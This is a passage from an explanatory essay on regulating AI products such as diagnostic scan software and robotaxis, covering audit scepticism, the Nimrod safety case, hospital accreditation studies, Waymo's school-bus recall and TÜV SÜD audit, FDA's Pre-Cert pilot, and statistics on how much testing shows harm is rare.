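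Pooling data across hospitals could solve part of the problem with the scan software. One hospital needs a year to collect 100 bleeds. If the software caught 80 of them, its true sensitivity would plausibly lie between 71% and 87%, which is just enough to show that it had fallen below 90%. Twenty such hospitals would collect 100 bleeds in under three weeks, so pooling would quickly expose a bad update that affected all of them. It would not help much with a fault caused by one hospital's new scanners, because the fault would be hard to see in an average that included the other 19.

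ECRI also runs a voluntary network for reporting problems, which it extended to AI in 2026. In its survey of 124 quality, safety, risk and compliance leaders, nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an error that reached a patient or affected care, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. Staff do notice some errors, but the survey cannot measure how often AI fails because it counted people rather than uses of the software. Schabacker also told hospitals to decide in advance who is authorized to switch a device off. If nobody is, staff may keep using a tool after monitoring has shown that it is failing.

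### Harm before anyone finds the fault

Critics object that monitoring in use turns patients and road users into test subjects. They argue that somebody has to be hurt, or nearly hurt, before the regulator learns anything, and that cyclists who share the road with autonomous vehicles never agreed to take part.

Supporters reply that waiting also harms people, although the victims can't be identified. Suppose five driving systems are ready for release. Four would each prevent 100 injuries a year, and the fifth would cause 200. Holding all five back for a year-long review that caught the bad one would avoid 200 injuries but fail to prevent 400. If all five were released immediately and the regulator recalled the bad one after three months, it would cause 50 injuries while the others prevented 400, a net reduction of 350 over the year.

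The result changes if bad systems are common or hard to detect. If three of the five systems were bad and none were recalled, the first year would bring 400 extra injuries. The reply is therefore stronger for robotaxis than for diagnostic software, because robotaxi crashes are usually obvious and manufacturers must report most of them. Researchers found the weakness in Epic's first sepsis model only after three years, by investigating it rather than through reports of harm.

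Releasing a product in stages can limit the harm a fault causes. Suppose a fault injures one person per million miles and each car drives 100 miles a day. A fleet of 50 cars would take about 200 days to cause the first injury, and a fleet of 2,500 would take four. If the regulator then took six months to act, the small fleet would injure about one more person during that time and the large fleet about 45 more.

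## The case that audits reassure more than they reveal

In company audits, product tests and crash reporting, regulators read documents that others prepared for them. Sceptics argue that a company can get better at preparing these documents without getting better at the work they describe. They also think a bad audit can be worse than none, because people stop asking questions once an auditor has signed off.

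### Michael Power's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to universities, hospitals and environmental management. Power argued that auditors usually can't judge such work directly, because there is too much of it and judging it takes a specialist. They check the organisation's own system for controlling the work instead. Organisations know this, so they build systems that are easy to check, with forms, targets and signatures. The auditors confirm that the system exists, and outsiders take the result as a judgement of the work itself.

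In some organisations, a small office deals with the auditors and everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff change their work to suit the audit. At the company that makes the scan software, a compliance team might write up the test records after engineers have released the new version, or the engineers might spend their week filling in a template on bias instead of looking through the scans on which the software failed.

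Power also noticed that a failed audit rarely discredits auditing. People blame the particular auditor and ask for more audits. These are tendencies, and Power did not measure how often they occur, so a sceptic of audits also needs cases and numbers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot air pipe in the fuselage, most likely after overflowing during refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the independent inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

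The aircraft did have a safety case, which new regulations had made compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of it, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

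BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the inquiry's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. These included the fire hazard from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".

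Nobody objected, mainly because nobody expected to find problems. Nimrods had flown for 30 years, so everyone involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as a form to complete. The crews and mechanics at the Nimrods' home base might have objected, but very few of them knew the safety case existed.

They would have had many errors to correct. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, lists these among others in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*:

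| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in that part of the fuselage | There was no such system there |
| The hot pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the piping had none |
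| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

If the leak rate in the last row applied to each whole aircraft, the air force, which had a few dozen Nimrods at most, would have needed about 3,000 flying continuously to produce a leak every fortnight.

An auditor who opened BAE's reports would have seen the unfinished hazards within an hour. The errors in the table are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. Somebody had to look inside the aircraft or ask a mechanic. The Military Aviation Authority adds that the false claim about fire suppression could have discouraged people from thinking further about a fire, which is the sceptics' most serious charge. An engineer who might otherwise have worried about a hot pipe so close to fuel could read in the safety case that somebody had already dealt with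 it.

### Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases"

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change who writes them and how. The inquiry recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write them themselves instead of paying contractors, and keep them short and easy to understand. Each type of aircraft would have one, backed by a single register of risks, and the people who fly and repair the aircraft would play a major part in writing it. The inquiry also recommended renaming it a "Risk Case", because the term "safety case" implies before the writing starts that the aircraft is safe.

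The faults extended beyond the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, complained that military safety cases were very long partly to justify consultants' invoices, and that auditors tended to look at the process rather than the substance. A former railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that, in their experience, auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

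The British military still calls them safety cases. Years after the inquiry, the Military Aviation Authority recognised that many still collected evidence without showing how it supported the claim of safety. It commissioned research on the problem, and the findings were reported in 2016. The authority's own audits had helped to expose the weakness, which had persisted despite 14 deaths and a scathing public report.

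### Death rates in accredited hospitals

Nimrod is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster. American hospitals provide broader evidence. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, a hospital must either be inspected by a state agency or pay an approved private organisation to accredit it. About three quarters choose accreditation, usually by the Joint Commission.

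*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using about 4.2 million admissions of older patients. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status.

| Within 30 days | Accredited | State-inspected |
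|---|---|---|
| Deaths, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |

With four comparisons, one can easily look significant by luck, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by four and required a p-value below 0.0125. Only the difference in medical readmissions met that threshold. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. Patients rated the accredited hospitals slightly lower, at 3.2 stars against 3.4, and hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

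These results are awkward for an industry that sells accreditation as a mark of quality. They do not show that inspection is useless, because the study compared two kinds of audit and included no unaudited hospitals. They also do not rule out a benefit from accreditation, since the plausible reduction in medical deaths ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.03).

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that the accredited and state-inspected hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital, while the Joint Commission accredited 216 major teaching hospitals. Major teaching hospitals receive the sickest patients, and billing records do not show how ill a patient was on arrival, so the comparison could hide a real benefit of accreditation.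 This criticism is fair, but Pellegrini also credits accreditation with 12,000 fewer deaths among more than three million patients, which assumes that it caused the whole difference. As Lam and colleagues point out, accredited hospitals may instead have more money to spend on quality.

Other studies tend to favour accreditation, but the evidence is inconclusive. The Joint Commission reviewed 170 statistical studies and found that 79% favoured accreditation or certification. But it sells accreditation, and many studies of hospital accreditation measure the procedures that inspectors check. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and 5 did not. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement there, and a possible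 rise in hospital deaths that the researchers could not explain.

### Fewer deaths while inspectors are in the building

In a 2017 study of 1,984 hospitals, Michael Barnett, Anupam Jena and other Harvard researchers compared Medicare patients admitted during a Joint Commission inspection week with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. The inspectors arrive without warning every 18 to 36 months, so a hospital has little chance to arrange for healthier patients that week.

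Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. Harvard's own account, Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, puts the reduction in risk at 1.5% overall and nearly 6% at major teaching hospitals. The raw rates imply a relative fall of 2.5%, so the 1.5% figure presumably reflects adjustments for differences between patients. A 1.5% reduction is roughly one fewer death for every 900 admissions.

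The inspectors watch practices such as hand-washing, medication and record-keeping. Yet the researchers found no change in hospital-acquired infections, pressure ulcers or non-fatal cardiac arrests, and only a small fall in complications after surgery. They suspect that doctors and nurses paid closer attention because someone was watching.

The effect faded soon after the inspectors left. A 1.5% reduction during one week in 18 months, or 78 weeks, averages about 0.02% over the whole period. The study cannot show whether the prospect of a visit also keeps standards higher during the other 77 weeks, because every hospital in it always faced that prospect.

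For AI products, this kind of benefit can come only from the people involved. The scan software will miss the same bleeds whether or not an inspector is present. But a radiologist might open the flagged scans sooner, and a robotaxi company's remote assistants might answer faster.

### What researchers call an AI audit

Aircraft makers and their regulators have long audited how an aircraft's parts work together. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for similar audits of AI. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits of how an AI model works with other software, its users or its surroundings. Of the 58, about a third concerned healthcare and about 5% concerned transport.

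The researchers then applied the conditions that aviation sets for such audits, including an external and independent auditor and a recognised standard. Most of the 58 were not independent. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, often because only insiders had access to the data and the model. More than half did not specify who the auditor was, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Some of the evidence also covered less than the label suggested. One audit of skin-cancer "systems" measured only the model's accuracy and left out the rest of the system.

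Sceptics can reasonably object to calling this work auditing, since a hospital buyer who hears that a product has passed an audit will imagine an outsider with a checklist. But about two thirds of the documents propose a method and do not report using one. The researchers also searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and did not set out to survey audits by FDA inspectors and notified bodies. Davis and colleagues cite the international single-audit programme for medical devices as an example of the access that AI auditors should have.

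### The defenders' reply

Defenders say that all this describes bad audits, and that the remedy is to do them properly. Haddon-Cave agreed, and called safety cases "invaluable tools in modern risk management". His Nimrod inquiry also criticised the ministry's team for failing to appoint a proper independent adviser to audit the safety case, so the Nimrod case can be read as an example of what happens without an audit.

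Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts three of the critics' main complaints: engineers look for evidence that a product is safe and overlook the rest, they often start the safety case only when the design is finished, and they treat the result as paperwork. Hawkins thinks a better method can fix these problems. Engineers would look for ways each step of the argument could be wrong before moving to the next. For an insulin pump, they would state the claim that it is safe for routine use, list hazards such as an overdose, and treat the claim as unproven until the evidence supported it. An independent reviewer would then examine the case, possibly several times during development.

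Defenders can also argue that if patients are less likely to die during the weeks when inspectors are present, an audit can do some good even when its checklist misses what matters. An authority could extend this benefit by making short, unannounced visits more often. In the 1990s the Joint Commission announced its visits, and *Hospital Quality*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, described back-to-back sessions that left inspectors little time to follow up leads.

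The reply shows that auditing isn't worthless, but it leaves much of the sceptical case unanswered. An outsider often can't tell a good audit from a bad one. QinetiQ's approval would have looked the same if its staff had studied BAE's reports for a month. The EU's rule that assessors of driving systems must list the documents they inspected helps a little, but the list doesn't show how carefully the assessors read each one.

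The benefit of better audits is also mostly unproven. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who research safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. Unless defenders of auditing can say in advance which audits are good, they can dismiss every failure as a bad audit, a habit Power described.

A better method helps least when everyone, including the auditor, already believes that the product is safe. Thirty years of flying produced that belief about the Nimrod, and a few hundred million miles with few injuries could produce it about a robotaxi. The engineers who look for flaws in their own argument will share the belief, and so may a reviewer who has approved the company's last five versions. Haddon-Cave's advice to involve the people who fly and repair the aircraft helps here, because they know how it behaves in ordinary use. An assessor could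 likewise talk to a robotaxi company's remote assistants and depot mechanics, or to the radiologists who read the scans that the software did not flag.

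## Does a well-run company mean a safe product?

There is very little direct evidence on whether disciplined companies make safer products, as supporters of company audits assume. Two cases come closest. In one, an outside firm approved a robotaxi company's procedures in the same autumn that the company's cars were driving past stopped school buses. In the other, the FDA spent five years exploring whether examining a software company could replace part of the review of its products.

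### What TÜV SÜD audited at Waymo

In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had completed two audits over several months, one covering Waymo's safety case programme and the other its remote assistance.

TÜV SÜD reviewed the policies of Waymo's safety case programme on how staff make a claim, find evidence for it and manage the process. It also interviewed employees to check that they apply the policies consistently. It confirmed that the programme follows a best-practice guide from AVSC, an industry consortium, and satisfies ISO 15026-2, an international standard on the structure and contents of safety cases. The auditors also reviewed training and working practices for remote assistance and spent several days watching operations. They confirmed that the training and practices follow another AVSC guide.

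TÜV SÜD therefore checked that procedures existed and that people followed them. Bijoy Bhaskaran, TÜV SÜD's director of mobility, described the work as demonstrating "procedural rigor and implementation evidence". In its announcement, Waymo mentions no test of the cars' driving and no error rate for the remote assistants.

Waymo described the audit more broadly, saying it "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor and operational excellence", both in general and in remote operations. CleanTechnica (2025) quoted the announcement at length under a headline that called the audit a "safety audit" of Waymo. Someone who read only the headline could easily think TÜV SÜD had tested the cars.

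### The school bus incidents

CleanTechnica's article appeared on 13 November 2025, four days before Waymo finished installing a fix for a fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the lights were still flashing.

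| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the faulty software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
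| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote assistant's mistake |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA acted on a media report from Atlanta about a Waymo car. According to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car first stopped for the bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

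The Austin school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it had a fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused to suspend service and said its updates were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News that Waymo would keep analysing the cars' performance and making the necessary fixes (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

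The incident on 12 January happened after the fix, on a clear, dry morning. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past with the stop arms still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them hit anyone. The board has not yet determined the probable cause.

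### What NHTSA's query means

The query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to another recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed.

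Waymo replied that it had greatly improved how its cars behave around school buses. It also said it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). In January, it told Reuters that the Austin incidents involved no collisions and that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week (Carrier Management, 2026).

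The fix may have helped even though most incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and there were roughly 35 school weeks between the update and the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and weekly bus encounters stayed constant, the fix could have cut weekly violations by more than 70% and most violations would still have come afterwards. Waymo's fleet also grew, which would raise the later count further. To calculate a rate, an outsider would need the total number of incidents, which NHTSA treats as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

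Some violations probably had a different cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault, but CBS News reports that the company had received 20 in Austin by 1 December. On 12 January the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer, which an update to the car's priorities would not prevent. The fix may therefore have corrected the fault it was written for and left others in place. Those faults would still be a serious danger to children crossing the road, and a recall is supposed to remove the danger rather than reduce it.

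### Why the incidents do not refute the audit

TÜV SÜD confirmed that Waymo's procedures matched published guidance and that staff followed them. Both findings can be true even if a Waymo car illegally passes a stopped school bus. Some of the procedures seem to have worked. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of this, which a badly run company might have learned about only from the police. Engineers found the cause the following month, and a committee approved an early fix.

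But the procedures did not stop the faulty release from reaching the road. An auditor could have confirmed that engineers tested that release and that a manager signed it off. To discover the fault, someone had to test the new software in front of a stopped school bus, on a track or in a simulator, and wait long enough to see whether the car stayed put. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the behaviour was new in autumn 2025, as Waymo's filing states, millions of good miles on earlier software did not predict it.

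An audit of procedures also can't show whether managers made the right decision. Waymo can document that its safety committee met on 30 October and that its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before deciding on a recall. Neither record shows whether the cars should have kept driving near schools in the meantime. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use for suspending operations when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law, and whether people outside the company should have a say.

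The mistake in Novi fell within the scope of the remote assistance audit, but a site visit was unlikely to reveal it. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, at four centres in the United States and the Philippines. If they answered one in 1,000 questions about school buses wrongly, auditors who watched 200 of these answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no mistake. The auditors would also have to compare each answer with the camera images, because a wrong "No" sounds the same as a correct one. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 school buses a week and asked for help with one in ten, that error rate would produce a wrong answer about every three weeks.

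The auditors could have learned more by asking Waymo for the assistants' error rate, or by having someone recheck a random sample of past answers. They could also have asked what the car does when an assistant is wrong. Waymo says its cars do not rely solely on the assistant's answer, but in this case the car had already stopped for the bus and drove on after the assistant replied.

TÜV SÜD had gone further in an earlier assessment. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) announced that the firm had independently reviewed its programme for working with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024) reported that this work included closed-course tests of whether the cars recognise officers' instructions. On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo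 had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they sometimes failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software had changed in the two years between the test and the recall, so the cars may have passed fairly in 2024. An officer on a closed course is also likely to signal more clearly than one at a crowded accident scene.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so none of this makes them unsafe overall. People were presumably driving the other five vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January, and School Transportation News reports that cameras on Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's rate of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times that of human drivers. If that is anywhere near right, a company can have good procedures and few crashes, and its cars can still be much worse than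 ordinary drivers in one situation where children are at risk.

The Waymo case is consistent with both views. Supporters of company audits can argue that a worse-run company would have had more incidents and found the cause later, and sceptics can argue that the parents in Austin learned nothing useful from the certificate. Finding out who is right requires comparing companies.

### FDA's Pre-Cert pilot

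In July 2017, FDA launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot because developers update software much faster than its rules for hardware assumed. FDA wanted to appraise a company once, then review each of its products more lightly and watch how they performed in use. The nine participants ranged from Apple and Johnson & Johnson to Tidepool, a nonprofit that makes diabetes software. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the agency stopped at nine because a federal law on paperwork requires special approval to ask ten or more organisations for the same information.

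The appraisals began as visits of three or four days. FDA later had companies send evidence in advance and did more of the work remotely, partly because of the pandemic, according to FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020). Its staff spoke to software engineers, clinical specialists, customer service and human resources. They collected 250 performance measures and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version after a bad update). FDA learned more about a company from such measures than from its written procedures alone. An auditor of the scan software company could ask how many defects reached hospitals last year and how long each took to fix, instead of asking to see the policy on defects.

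FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. It took applications it had already decided, hid some of the software documents, and gave reviewers information from the appraisal instead. The reviewers still needed some of the hidden material to reach a comparable decision, and what they needed varied. Brief summaries of an appraisal were the least useful and raised more questions than they answered. FDA concluded that reviewers should get either a plain statement that the company had passed or a detailed report.

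In 2019, FDA's early tests suggested that appraising a company "could be sufficient" to let its software onto the market, according to Citeline's *One Small Step For US FDA*. But at least one critic said FDA had left the most important questions unanswered.

FDA then struggled to get enough data. It could formally use the new approach only for De Novo applications, which cover low- and moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent, and the nine companies had few of these. A De Novo decision also sets requirements for every later device that claims to be equivalent, so FDA could not confine the experiment to the volunteers. FDA could not require the companies to provide extra information. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that were hard to compare. FDA had also started the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid narrowing the design too early, and the results were too vague to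 support a decision on a product. Measures of patient benefit were harder to find than measures of how the software ran.

FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022, saying the approach was not practical under existing law and that a new system would need legislation. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reports that at least one expert felt vindicated, having warned FDA early on that it lacked the legal authority.

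FDA also concluded that a company appraisal could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, a limit that new legislation would not have removed. It could not yet identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends* attributes this largely to the wide range of products and uses. FDA still thought appraisals could shorten reviews by covering whatever a company does the same way for every product.

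This division of work makes sense. Suppose the scan software company also sells a program that finds broken ribs. The same engineers may track bugs and release updates for both programs, so one appraisal can cover these tasks. But the company trained the two models on different patients, and its skill at tracking bugs doesn't show how many bleeds or fractures they miss.

The pilot did not test whether well-run companies make safer products. FDA assumed that consistent, rigorous development processes result in safe and effective software. Its tests compared appraisals with the judgement of its own reviewers, not with what later happened to patients. It also sought companies that already had a strong culture of quality, so it had no badly run ones for comparison. Nine companies would have been too few in any case, because the correlation between appraisal scores and safety would have to be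 about 0.67 or stronger to be statistically significant at the usual threshold.

### Comparing audit scores with later incidents

A better test would follow many companies over time. Auditors would score each one against the same criteria and publish the scores. Over the next two or three years, researchers would measure the rate of harmful incidents relative to how much each product was used, and check whether companies with better scores had lower rates. The auditors would have to finish scoring before the incidents occurred, because anyone who already knows about a recall will easily find faults in the company's procedures.

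Medical devices are the more promising field for such a study. Auditors in the international single-audit programme already grade each failing they find from 1 to 5, but the regulators keep the reports confidential. Suppose 10% of companies with good scores had a serious recall within two years, and 20% of those with poor scores did. Researchers would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to compare companies that make similar devices, since devices that combine software with hardware have far more recalls than software alone.

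Incident counts can also be misleading. A careful company looks harder for its own mistakes and reports more of them, so it may appear less safe than a careless one. Researchers therefore need a count that doesn't depend on the company. Austin's school buses provide one. In 2024 the district put cameras on all 519 of them, and the cameras record every vehicle that passes illegally, whether a person or software is driving. In Atlanta, someone had to see a violation for it to be reported. Koopman thinks this difference explains why most of the reports about Waymo came from Austin.

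Too few companies run robotaxis today for a comparison of this kind. The UN rules could change that after they take effect in 2027, since authorities in many countries will then audit makers and track how their cars perform. But researchers will need authorities to publish graded results, because every company on the road will hold a certificate.

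## How much testing would show that serious harm is rare?

Nobody has yet shown that companies with good audit scores cause fewer injuries, so a regulator who wants evidence about the product still has to test it or watch it in use. The amount of evidence needed depends mainly on how rare the harm is. A few thousand scans can show roughly what share of bleeds the scan software misses, but showing that a robotaxi seldom kills anyone takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

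### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a product has the same small probability p of causing harm, independent of the other uses. The probability that a single use causes no harm is 1 − p, so the probability that n uses all cause no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Testers who have seen n uses and no harm can then ask how large p could be before their clean record would look like remarkable luck. By convention, that means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

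n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the statistical rule of three, a product used 100 times without harm could still plausibly have a true harm rate as high as 3%. At any higher rate, such a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%, because that probability also depends on what the testers knew about the product beforehand.

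| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures at all |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of a company's records contain a certain fault | 30 records |
| The scan software misses at most 5% of large bleeds | 60 large bleeds |
| A robotaxi fleet's death rate is no higher than the US average | 272 million miles |
| A driving system meets the EU's suggested limit of one death per ten million hours | 30 million hours |

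### How many miles without a death?

American roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Dividing 3 by that rate gives a required distance of about 272 million miles. Newer estimates cover only part of a year and change that distance by about a tenth at most. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives a rate of 1.12, which would require 268 million.

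*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. The two answers nearly match because the American death rate was almost the same in both years. The distance seemed out of reach in 2016, when Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed 12.5 years. By June 2026, Waymo alone had driven roughly 275 million miles.

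That does not answer the question for Waymo, because the calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths in any of its crashes. Deaths count whoever was at fault, as they do in the national rate. A fleet with one death would need 431 million miles to support the same claim, and one with two deaths would need 572 million. The national average is also a lenient benchmark for a city taxi, since it includes motorcycles, whose riders die about 20 times as often per mile. If the competent and careful driver in the UN rules had half the average death rate, the required distance without a death would double to 545 million miles. A regulator could also accept weaker evidence, such as the 50% confidence the car industry sometimes uses for components. With the national average as the benchmark, that would cut the distance to 63 million miles.

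Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles if the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. With a 5% advantage, it would need 215 billion. They also found that estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles, which would take their fleet of 100 cars 400 years. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, questioned the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but regulators would still have to put 100,000 cars on the road before they had the estimate.

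*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the mileage models of RAND and two companies for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism does not affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from an exact formula. It makes little difference to the 11 billion, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But it matters for a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, the approximate formula would give 176 million miles. That is too few, because even 176 million miles without a death would not rule out the human rate. An exact calculation gives about 570 million.

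Injuries are common enough that claims about them can rest on existing data. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, or show a 20% improvement in about 161 million miles. Concluding that deaths have fallen by the same percentage as injuries requires assuming that a robotaxi's few serious crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's.

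### Adding up miles from different versions and cities

The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini accepts RAND's conclusion but points out that the inference assumes the system and how it is used don't change (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Robotaxi companies change both all the time.

If ten software versions each drive an equal share of a fleet's 272 million miles without a death, the total supports a claim about their average death rate. But the version now on the road has driven only 27 million miles, and that record alone can't rule out a death rate ten times the human one. The same applies to places. If 250 million of the miles came from dry, sunny cities and 22 million from a snowy one, the fleet's death rate in the snowy city could plausibly be 12 times the national average.

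A company that counts the miles driven by all versions toward the current one has to argue that no update made the car less safe. It can support this with tests of each release, but then the conclusion depends on those tests as well as on the miles. Pooling the miles can also be unfair to the company, because a death caused by a fault fixed years ago still counts against today's software.

Cars with the same software are also not independent tests, because they share its faults. If the software mishandles an unusual layout of cones, a thousand cars that have never encountered that layout provide no more evidence about it than one car would.

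### How many patients?

Diagnostic software is easier to measure because the testers count right and wrong answers, and even a good product gets some wrong. If n patients have the condition and the software detects a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). To estimate a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 percentage points, testers therefore need

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

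patients with the condition. If 2% of head scans show a bleed, it takes about 6,900 scans to find them. An equally precise figure for a subgroup that makes up one patient in ten, such as people over 85, takes about 69,000 scans. Narrowing the overall margin to 2 points takes 864 bleeds, or about 43,000 scans.

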